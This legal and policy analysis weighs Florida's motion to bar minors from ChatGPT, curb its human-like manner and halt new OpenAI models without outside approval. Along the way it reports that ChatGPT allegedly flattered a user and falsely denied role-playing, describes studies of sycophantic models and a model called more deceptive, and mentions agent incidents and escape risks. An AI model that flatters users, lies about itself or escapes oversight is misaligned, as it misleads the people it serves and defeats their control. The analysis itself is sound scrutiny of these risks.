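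None of this evidence measures whether using ChatGPT makes teenagers worse off over time. The four-week MIT experiment that the state relies on for its claims about loneliness comes closest, but its 981 participants were adults. The deaths described in the complaint show how badly a conversation can go, but they cannot show how common such conversations are or how many teenagers a chatbot has steered towards help.

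In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the rate is the same among minors, which is only an assumption, 150,000 out of 100 million young users would have such conversations each week. With that many, even a safeguard that rarely fails would fail some of them.

Evidence of benefits is also mixed. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found it helpful. But people in distress may like advice that a clinician would consider poor, and the chatbots in Clark's study often agreed when they should have objected.

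The strongest study of learning, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), compared unrestricted and restricted chatbots. Classes covering nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school were randomly assigned to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or, as a control group, with only books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hint version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the control group, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as the control group.

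OpenAI could cite this experiment in support of its homework protections, because a safer design removed nearly all the damage. The state could reply that students with no AI lost nothing on the exam. Both points would be correct, but the study covers only a few mathematics lessons, so it cannot settle whether teenagers should have a chatbot at home.

### A total ban compared with safeguards

The argument for a ban is that the worst harm is permanent and safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations, which are the kind a lonely or obsessive teenager is likely to have. Parents cannot watch for such failures because the parental controls do not show them the chats. On this view, saving a few lives matters more than convenient help with homework, which a 15-year-old can do with a textbook.

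The order would apply only to OpenAI, so a teenager blocked from ChatGPT could open Gemini or a companion app within a minute. This weakens the argument above, which would be persuasive if a ban kept vulnerable teenagers away from chatbots. Teenagers who stayed on ChatGPT by passing as adults would lose the teen version's limits and parental alerts. Some of the most determined users, who may also be the most dependent, would therefore have less protection than they do now. The ban's benefit depends heavily on how many teenagers would stop using chatbots and how many would switch to another one or lie about their age, and no study described above measured that.

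The state is asking for more than its own sources recommend. According to the complaint, Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT or other AI for companionship. Homework and searches are different uses, and a court could protect minors from AI companionship without forbidding those uses.

The evidence better supports an order to strengthen and test the existing safeguards. A judge could require OpenAI to use the teen version for every Florida account whose owner has not proved they are an adult. Minors would lose less by being honest about their age, and adults could still use the limited version without showing identification. The judge could also require teenagers to link a parent's account and have an independent group measure how often the protections fail. However, some teenagers cannot safely involve a parent, especially those asking about abuse at home or about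 their sexuality.

One good reason for a judge to be less patient with safeguards is that OpenAI had years to build them and released the teen version only after several families and a state had sued. If OpenAI's records showed that it knew the current protections were failing badly, a temporary ban until it fixed them would be easier to defend than a ban based on tests from 2025.

### Free speech and age limits

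The First Amendment stops government from restricting speech without adequate justification, whether by statute or court order, and it protects minors too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children and held that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

Florida's best recent precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, a much harder test that most laws fail.

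*Paxton* helps the state on age checks, because the Court accepted that adults may have to prove their age, even if some find this a burden. It gives much less support to the ban itself, because the Texas law kept minors from material they had no constitutional right to see, whereas most of what a teenager reads on ChatGPT, such as chemistry and history, is material that a state normally may not forbid. The decision would support an order requiring age checks for sexual content far better than an order barring minors from the whole service.

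Florida's social media law, HB 3, which the legislature passed in 2024, is a closer comparison. It bars children under 14 from opening accounts on certain platforms and lets 14- and 15-year-olds have them if a parent consents, according to Ocala Gazette's *State seeks OK to enforce social media law*. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and NetChoice, challenged the law and argued for blocking it in *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In June 2025 Judge Mark Walker ruled that HB 3 probably violated the First Amendment and stopped Florida from enforcing it. Uthmeier appealed, arguing that the law regulates commercial activity and not speech.

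In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, suspended Walker's injunction, letting Florida enforce HB 3 while the appeal continued. The majority thought the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but it did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. Walker also decided the Snapchat case, Bloomberg Government reported, and the refusal there rested on the same view of HB 3. The panel's decision considerably weakens that refusal.

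The Highlands judge does not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit on a constitutional question, though its view would carry weight. OpenAI would point out that HB 3 applies to platforms with particular features, such as endless scrolling, that the legislature had identified as addictive, and that it does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds. HB 3 is also a statute, while Florida is now asking for an injunction, which the Supreme Court treats with more suspicion. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Court held that an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. A ban on all minors is vulnerable under that test if the judge thinks a well-run teen version would prevent most of the harm.

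The state could try to avoid this argument by denying that a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando gave that idea some support in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed most of the suit to continue. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. A ban would raise a further difficulty because it would also stop teenagers from writing to ChatGPT and using it to find information, and those activities are easier to recognise as speech than the software's replies.

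### Character.AI and Florida's stalled AI bill

Character.AI later did voluntarily much of what Florida now wants from OpenAI. In October 2025, facing lawsuits and questions from regulators, it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its AI characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited minors' chats to two hours a day. Minors could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company used its own software to predict users' ages and Persona for people who needed to prove theirs.

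Character.AI's example shows that a chatbot company can exclude minors from its main feature and stay in business, but OpenAI's situation is different. Character.AI said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, and its product existed mainly for conversation with invented characters, the use that worries researchers most. OpenAI would also lose minors who use ChatGPT for homework and research. And Character.AI could change its own rule if the age checks worked badly, while OpenAI would need a judge's permission.

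The "AI Bill of Rights," which stalled in the Florida House in 2026, was milder than the motion's request. It would have required a parent's consent before a minor could have an account on a companion chatbot platform. Consenting parents could have read their child's conversations and limited the child's hours on the platform, which is more than OpenAI offers parents.

| Measure | Who loses access | Role of parents | Outcome |
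|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules | Under-13s | Permission for ages 13 to 17; optional linked account | In use |
| Character.AI's limits | Under-18s, from open-ended chat only | None that restores the chats | In use since November 2025 |
| HB 3 (social media) | Under-14s | Consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court allowed enforcement in November 2025 |
| Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Minors without parental consent | Consent, access to chats, time limits | Stalled in the House in 2026 |
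| Florida's motion | Everyone under 18 | None | No ruling reported |

Both of the legislature's measures leave parents a say over at least some teenagers. This appears to have been deliberate, since Governor DeSantis vetoed a stricter version of the social media law in 2024 and signed HB 3 after lawmakers added the consent rule for 14- and 15-year-olds. Under the motion, a single judge would take that choice away from every parent in the state, before trial and under a general consumer law. A narrower order requiring verified parental consent for teenagers would be closer to what Florida's lawmakers have been willing to support. OpenAI would also find it much harder to oppose, because it already tells teenagers to get permission.

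## The request to limit ChatGPT's human-like manner

The requested limit on how ChatGPT talks would mostly affect adults, who generally know that it is software. If the court barred minors from ChatGPT, the limit would affect only adults. Even without a ban, the teen version already has limits of this kind.

"Stop pretending it's human," Uthmeier said in a video quoted in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). In the motion, Florida objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its first-person language, and to the way it prolongs conversations, Stan reported. The reasoning for both objections is in the June complaint, in which the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to collect data from minors. The state calls the design "purposeful" and says that a chatbot that seems to care wins people's trust, so they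 talk longer and reveal more.

### Can people be deceived if they know it is a machine?

To show deception, the state has to identify a false belief that ChatGPT's manner encourages.

ChatGPT's users probably do not believe that a person is typing the replies. The complaint cites a 2025 experiment in which people held text conversations with a human and an AI model at the same time and had to say which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but the researchers had told the model to play a young person who knew internet slang. Without a persona, it passed as human only 36% of the time. The participants also had to guess which conversation was with the AI, whereas ChatGPT's users know they are using an AI product.

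The complaint also suggests that users may make a subtler mistake and think they are talking to "an actual aware artificial intelligence". In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans, 67% thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and frequent users were more likely to think so. A court document published by the Vermont Judiciary describes a man who tried to stop software updates because he believed they would end four "autonomous presences". A belief that most people share is hard to dismiss as unreasonable. But the survey does not show that ChatGPT's wording caused the belief, since films and news stories also encourage people to think of AI as conscious.

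It would also be hard to prove the belief false. Many researchers doubt that current chatbots feel anything, but no accepted test can settle the question. The state could avoid this problem by relying on the FTC's rule that companies are expected to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. OpenAI has no evidence that ChatGPT is ever "happy to help". The company would answer that this is a polite phrase, like the recorded message "we're sorry to keep you waiting", and that nobody takes it literally.

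People can also respond emotionally to a machine without believing anything false. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was a program, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Similarly, people cry at films without thinking the actors have died. If ChatGPT's warmth works like this, it may influence people a great deal without deceiving them.

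Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, is a better example for the state. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged this belief for weeks and advised him to buy a subscription to develop his theory. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it allegedly replied, "No, I'm not role-playing". A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks asked a sincere question about the conversation, got a false answer and paid money. A judge could forbid false answers like this one and still let ChatGPT call itself "I".

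The deception claim is also relatively strong for children. When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and a ten-year-old may well believe a chatbot that says it cares. But this supports an order about children's accounts, which Florida wants to close altogether.

### Can a design be unfair without deceiving anyone?

A practice can be unfair even if customers understand it perfectly. In 2016, a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging parents for in-app purchases their children made without permission, and the FTC did not need to show that Amazon had lied.

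Florida could argue that ChatGPT's human-like manner is unfair because it makes people dependent. Under the FTC's test for unfairness, the state would first have to show a substantial injury. The FTC has said since 1980 that emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, though risks to health and safety can be. Loneliness is therefore a weak basis for the claim, but a suicide would clearly count as a substantial injury.

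The state would still have to connect the death to the chatbot's human-like manner. In Adam Raine's case, much of the alleged harm came from dangerous information, which would have been just as dangerous in an impersonal style. The complaint's clearest link between the human-like manner and a death is its allegation that ChatGPT asked him to make their conversation the first place "where someone actually sees you". If that quotation is accurate, the chatbot presented itself as someone who understood him better than his family did.

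OpenAI can argue that adults who dislike ChatGPT's human-like manner can avoid it. Since late 2025, ChatGPT's settings have let users choose a more professional or efficient style and reduce its warmth. This is a good argument for most users, but a person who has come to depend on the chatbot's affection is unlikely to switch it off. The judge would have to decide whether a setting makes harm "reasonably avoidable" for people whose judgement the product may already have affected.

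### Where the manner comes from

ChatGPT's human-like manner begins with its training data. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. People write "I", apologise and console each other, so the model learns to produce the same patterns. This matches the complaint, which says that ChatGPT mimics emotion "because it predicts that is how a human would respond".

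A model is erratic after this stage. It might answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions also appear online. OpenAI therefore trains it further on example conversations and on ratings. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The chatbot's model is then trained to give answers that score well. People tend to like friendly answers that agree with them, so this further training can reward flattery. OpenAI said that it had made extra use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its overly flattering update of April 2025, and that this had weakened its other checks on flattery.

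OpenAI also shapes ChatGPT's manner deliberately. It trains its models using its Model Specifications, which include rules on how warm the models should be. ChatGPT also receives hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, with every conversation. Some product features make ChatGPT seem more human too. The memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, lets it ask after a user's sick dog by name, and its voice mode can pause, laugh and sound sympathetic.

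| Source of the manner | What it adds | Rough time OpenAI would need to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text | Fluent conversation, first-person language, expressions of emotion | Many months, and no known way to remove it completely |
| Training on examples and ratings | Friendliness, agreement, offers of more help | Weeks |
| Model Specifications | Rules on warmth, honesty and claims about feelings | Days to rewrite, but weeks to train into a model |
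| System prompt | Tone and forbidden phrases | Hours or days |
| Memory and voice | Familiarity, apparent sympathy | Days to switch off, longer to redesign |

These times are estimates, but OpenAI has shown that it can change ChatGPT's tone quickly. In April 2025 it reduced ChatGPT's flattery by editing the system prompt on a Sunday night, then took about a day to restore the previous version of the model. That August, users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer about a week after its release. The company would therefore struggle to convince a judge that it could not adjust the tone during the lawsuit.

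Strict compliance would be much harder. Models do not follow instructions perfectly, especially in long conversations, so ChatGPT would sometimes still say "I". OpenAI could add a filter to catch the word, but people also ask ChatGPT to write job applications, speeches and stories, which often need the first person. An order would have to distinguish what ChatGPT says about itself from what it writes for someone else.

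A sudden change could also hurt the people the state wants to protect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. If a judge orders OpenAI to make ChatGPT less human-like, the judge might want the company to warn users first and make the change gradually.

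### What a compliant answer might look like

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they have failed their driving test for the second time and asks what to do. A typical answer might be (this example is invented):

> I'm so sorry, that's really frustrating after all the work you've put in! I'd start with the examiner's notes, because they'll show us what went wrong, and then practise your two weakest skills near the test centre. You've got this! Want me to make you a two-week plan?

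Without first-person or emotional language, and without the closing question, it might become:

The examiner's notes show what went wrong, so they're a good place to start. You could then practise your two weakest skills near the test centre. Many people pass on a later attempt.

The second answer is shorter, and most people would find it just as useful. It no longer claims to feel sorry, and it drops "us", which made the chatbot sound like a partner. But it still responds to one person's problem in fluent English and seems to have opinions about what they should do first. Its last sentence offers comfort without mentioning any feeling. Someone who talked to this version every evening could still become attached to it.

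Removing "I" can also make answers less clear. "I don't know" means that ChatGPT lacks the answer, whereas "the answer is unknown" suggests that nobody has it. "This system has no information about that" is accurate but clumsy. In the first version of the driving-test answer, the state would have a much stronger deception claim against "I'm so sorry" than against "I'd start with the examiner's notes", because only the apology implies a feeling. An order against claims of emotion, friendship or human experience would address most of the state's concerns and still let ChatGPT use "I".

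### What the experiments found

The complaint relies on a four-week trial that it attributes to the MIT Media Lab, without mentioning that OpenAI researchers were among the trial's authors. Their involvement could help the state, because it shows that the company was aware of possible problems by March 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

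The more human-like versions did not have clearly worse results. People who used either voice initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

The state also quotes the link between heavy use and loneliness, which is harder to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot beyond the minimum. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots and no group whose chatbot lacked first-person language, so it cannot show whether the order Florida seeks would make anyone less lonely.

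In a 2024 study, Michelle Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated AI system that called itself either "I" or "the system". The word "I" made people rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but only for one of the topics tested. Adding a spoken voice had a broader effect on trust. If the state is mainly worried about misplaced trust, this suggests that ChatGPT's voice mode deserves more attention than its use of "I".

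A trial of 3,532 people that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025 gives the state more support. Some participants used a chatbot for a month, and the researchers varied how strongly the model was set to form a relationship with the user. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as time passed, but they became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The month of use did not measurably improve their wellbeing. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, so an order that banned only extreme behaviour could miss the behaviour that produces the most attachment.

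Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In a 2026 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions rose by about seven percentage points on average. The models were also more likely to agree with a false belief, particularly when the user seemed sad. Models trained to sound cold did not lose accuracy in the same way. The result helps Florida because it links ChatGPT's friendly manner to the claim that it is unreliable. But the researchers trained these models themselves, and OpenAI could have found ways to make ChatGPT warm without the same loss.

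Another 2026 study suggests that changing the style would not be enough. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, people who received flattering advice about a conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for the answers' style, so flattery from a chatbot that stopped saying "I" could still have this effect.

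Other findings favour OpenAI. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person. Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested human-like design on 3,500 people in ten countries in 2025. The design made people see the chatbot as more human, but did not consistently increase their trust in it or how much they used it. The effect differed between countries, and some design choices that increased trust in Brazil reduced it in Japan.

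The request about prolonging conversations has better experimental support, though mostly from other products. De Freitas also studied how popular companion apps responded when people said goodbye. In about two out of five cases, the app tried to keep them talking by using guilt, curiosity or a similar tactic. In experiments, the most effective tactics increased the number of messages after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. ChatGPT was not one of the apps, and an offer to write a study plan is much milder than a plea not to leave. The state would need similar tests of ChatGPT.

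Two statistics in the complaint are weaker evidence than they appear. The state says about half of users have sought "psychological support" from AI, but the survey behind the figure covered only AI users with ongoing mental health conditions. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Users had chosen to share those conversations, and many of the "yes" answers may have been correct.

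### Companion chatbot laws

Lawmakers elsewhere have responded to the same worries mostly by requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The table compares three sets of rules with Florida's request.

| Rules | Services covered | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclosure if a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human; a plan for suicidal users; break reminders every three hours for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
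| New York's AI companion law | AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship | Regular notices that the user is not talking to a human; a plan for users at risk of self-harm | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction | Disclosure; reminders after two hours; no encouragement of dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
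| Florida's motion | ChatGPT | No human attributes, including first-person language; no prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | No ruling reported |

The two American laws may cover ChatGPT, since it remembers users and can hold personal conversations, but OpenAI could argue that people mainly use it as a tool. California's law lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York's leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

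China's rules go furthest and come closest to Florida's theory because they treat emotional dependence as a harm in itself, but they exempt work assistants and question-answering services that do not offer continuing emotional interaction. None of the three sets of rules forbids a chatbot to say "I", so Florida is asking for a stricter limit on language than legislators in California and New York or regulators in China have adopted.

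The state can reply that it does not need a special law. EPIC agrees, and has urged other states to use their existing powers against AI companies. The state can also argue that disclosure does not work well. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and some users became deeply attached to them anyway. This suggests that Florida may need more than a label, but it does not show that removing first-person language would work any better, and no government appears to have tried it.

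### Is a chatbot's output speech?

An order about how ChatGPT talks raises a First Amendment question that an order about advertising mostly avoids. The main ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Orlando case that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI's owner after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a fictional character. Garcia (2025) later told the US Senate that companies had designed chatbots to "blur the line between human and machine". She is a grieving parent and a plaintiff, and her account mainly concerns Character.AI, but it closely resembles Florida's theory about ChatGPT.

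The company asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbots to video games and songs, which the First Amendment protects even when someone blames them for a death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbots' output as speech because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

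The Cheddar headline *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* goes further than the ruling. The company had asserted its own and its users' rights, not a chatbot's, and Conway left the question open. Cheddar also quotes Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky, a law professor at the University of Florida, who called the order "a potential test case for some broader issues involving AI". It never became one because the parties settled in January 2026.

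In the same ruling, Conway allowed Garcia's FDUTPA claim to continue, which may help Florida more. The claim alleged that some of the company's characters had presented themselves as real people and qualified therapists. A Florida judge could apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT, but the facts are weaker because ChatGPT normally says it is an AI when asked.

The best argument that chatbot output is speech starts with users' right to receive information and ideas. An explanation can be useful to them even if software wrote it. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued along these lines in 2023, and also pointed to the rights of the companies that build the models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. OpenAI can argue that it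 makes similar choices when it decides how ChatGPT should answer.

The law professor Peter Salib, however, has argued that AI output is not protected speech because nobody at the company intends or knows what a particular answer will say. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned in *Moody* whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to AI. The argument is fairly strong for an unexpected answer about mathematics, but weaker for ChatGPT's tone, which OpenAI describes in written rules and adjusts on purpose.

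Evidence that OpenAI chose ChatGPT's warm manner would strengthen the company's claim that the manner is its own expression, but it would also support the state's allegation that the design is "purposeful". OpenAI could avoid this problem by relying mainly on its users' rights.

If ChatGPT's output is speech, a general ban on human-like language would be difficult to defend. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the emotional force of words as well as the ideas they convey. The state would have a stronger case for restricting statements that mislead customers into spending money, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. ChatGPT's alleged advice that Brooks should upgrade might count as such speech, but most conversations with ChatGPT are not advertisements.

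A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend. Courts usually let states require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information that prevents deception. A reminder in long conversations that ChatGPT is an AI would probably meet that standard, but a notice that it has no feelings might not, because OpenAI could argue that the claim is scientifically disputed.

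## The request to bar new models without independent oversight

Florida's third main request would affect people far outside the state. It would stop OpenAI from developing a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. Under that wording, OpenAI could presumably design the guardrails itself and have an outsider approve them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* describes a stricter condition that would require both outside guardrails and outside approval.

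### What the request leaves open

Florida's Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610 requires an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail and "without reference to a pleading or another document". The judge therefore could not simply order OpenAI to adopt the guardrails described in the motion or to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The order would have to define what counts as a new model and as development, and specify the overseer and the standard that a model must meet.

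OpenAI alone decides whether a change deserves a new model name, so if the order depended on names, the company could make a large change under an old one. The amount of computing used in training is harder to manipulate. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it counts later training towards the total. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of changes in a model's behaviour. The update that made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025 probably added little to the computing already spent on GPT-4o.

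"Development" could mean anything from a small experiment to the final tests before release. If it includes all training, the order would also stop some safety research, because researchers who study how models learn to deceive have to train models to deceive. If it means only release, the order would do little about the agent incidents described in the motion, most of which involved models that OpenAI was still testing or using internally.

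The United States has no licensing system for AI auditors, so the judge would have to choose an overseer or say how to choose one. Candidates include METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. A Florida judge could not force either to take the job. FDUTPA lets a court appoint a special magistrate to carry out specialised work for the judge, but the magistrate would need technical staff and access to OpenAI's systems. If nobody suitable agreed to serve, the conditional ban would become a complete ban on new models.

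The standard may be the hardest part to write. Rohrer's report, *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, describes Uthmeier as wanting development to stop until the products are "safe enough for the general public". That test differs from requiring approved guardrails, since a model can have guardrails and still be dangerous. Experts also disagree about how to measure the danger. In an October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, for example, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but it also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A court that needed a yes or no from such a reviewer would have to decide in advance how much confidence was enough.

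Courts have given OpenAI much clearer orders. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred the company from using the name "io" for AI devices while a trademark case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). OpenAI can comply by choosing another name, and anyone can check whether it has. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* also made specific requests, asking that OpenAI cut off one user, keep him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026).

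### How the order would apply to an update

What the order Florida seeks would cover depends heavily on its definitions, as a recent OpenAI update shows. By late September, OpenAI had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A Free Press Journal headline quoted a description of the model as "More Deceptive Than Predecessor". Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had made it by training the existing GPT-6 Astra further, and that the order was already in force. The table compares a broad reading, which covers any change to a model's parameters from the start of training, with a narrow one, which covers only the release of a model trained from scratch.

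| Step | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-6 Astra further | Needs outside approval | Allowed |
| Test the result for deception | Allowed only if an outsider approved the training | Allowed |
| Let OpenAI's staff use it | Needs outside approval | Allowed |
| Release it in ChatGPT | Needs outside approval | Allowed, because it is an update |
| Give the old model new standing instructions | Probably allowed, because its parameters stay the same | Allowed |

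On the narrow reading, the order would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing an update that the company itself had found too deceptive, though it might still apply to the next model OpenAI trained from scratch.

Under the broad reading, oversight would begin before there was a model to test for deception. At first, an overseer could assess only OpenAI's plan, its training methods and the security of the computers it meant to use. Those are worth checking, since OpenAI's own safety case had wrongly assumed that an agent could not reach the live internet. But the overseer would still have to test the model after training.

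The broad reading would also delay safety fixes. If OpenAI discovered that ChatGPT was giving dangerous answers to suicidal users, it might need to retrain the model, and the order would make it wait for approval. The judge could exempt safety updates, but one update often changes many things, some of them unintentionally. OpenAI presumably did not intend to make GPT-6.1 more deceptive. A better order might allow training on systems that an outsider had inspected and require a second review before release. Florida could propose this, but it would have to explain what each review involved.

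Vague wording could work against either side. Contempt would be hard to prove, so Florida would struggle to punish OpenAI if it read the order narrowly and continued work that the judge meant to forbid. But a mistake could expose Altman personally, so OpenAI's lawyers might still advise it to stop anything doubtful, and the company might then halt useful work that the order was not intended to cover.

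### Can claims about ChatGPT support an order on research?

Uthmeier's aims in June were much narrower. He said OpenAI should pay and should change "the program to ensure there are parental controls", Law360 reported. To get an order restricting future models, the state has to show that OpenAI's research is part of the practices alleged in the complaint or that controlling the research is necessary to stop those practices.

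FDUTPA applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods, services and other things of value. The definition does not mention developing them. The state can answer that nobody can provide a product without making it first, and that OpenAI trains models in order to sell them. That argument is reasonable for a model that will soon go into ChatGPT, but weaker for an experiment that OpenAI never intends to release.

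Florida's best argument is that ChatGPT's alleged defects, such as flattering users or helping them plan a crime, come largely from how OpenAI trains and tests its models. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed its testing. If the state proves this, a judge could reasonably conclude that correcting the advertisements would not be enough. FDUTPA would also let the judge act before the next model hurt someone.

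The state can also argue that outside review is a moderate remedy because it would let OpenAI continue its business once someone without a financial interest had checked the work. According to Slashdot, the motion cites OpenAI's essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, which both support enforced slowdowns if necessary. These documents help show that the restriction is reasonable, but they cannot expand what FDUTPA allows a court to do, and neither can the "mast" argument.

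OpenAI's best reply is that a model cannot deceive or injure consumers who have no access to it. If the judge thought OpenAI's tests were inadequate, an order against releasing unreviewed models in Florida would protect ChatGPT users there from the dangers the complaint alleges. A ban on training would mainly add protection against agents that escape during development, a risk that has little to do with how OpenAI treats its customers.

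Precedent on temporary injunctions also favours OpenAI. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court rejected a preliminary freeze on assets because the final judgment could not have dealt with those assets. The ruling concerns federal procedure, so Florida's courts do not have to follow it, but its reasoning is persuasive. It would support an objection that the temporary order Florida now seeks goes further than the permanent ones it requested in June.

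Another judge has already refused to interrupt OpenAI's business before a trial. In 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied a request by Elon Musk and his company xAI to stop several OpenAI activities that they said violated antitrust and state law (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, and the judge offered a faster trial on his central claim instead. Florida has an easier test to meet under *Bilotti*, but a faster trial would be a sensible option in Highlands County too, because it would let a judge hear from experts before making decisions about research.

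Finally, OpenAI can object that the order would leave its rivals free to continue, but this does not defeat Florida's request, because law enforcers do not have to sue every offender at once. Nonprofit groups have taken a broader approach, suing Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI over catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

### Public nuisance

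The nuisance claim fits the danger from escaped agents better than FDUTPA does. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets, and does not require a sale. Slashdot reports that in the motion, Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man".

Section 60.05 of Florida's statutes lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance and lets a judge grant a temporary injunction without a bond. But the section's definition of a nuisance mostly covers buildings and other places that endanger or annoy a community, such as drug houses, and OpenAI's research is very different. Florida could rely on the broader judge-made law of nuisance, but then it would probably have to prove irreparable harm and meet the other parts of the ordinary test for an injunction.

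*Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001) is an awkward precedent for the state. Miami-Dade County had sued gun manufacturers to make them redesign their products. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal and called the request an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". OpenAI could make almost the same argument about AI models, especially since the legislature had just failed to pass an AI bill.

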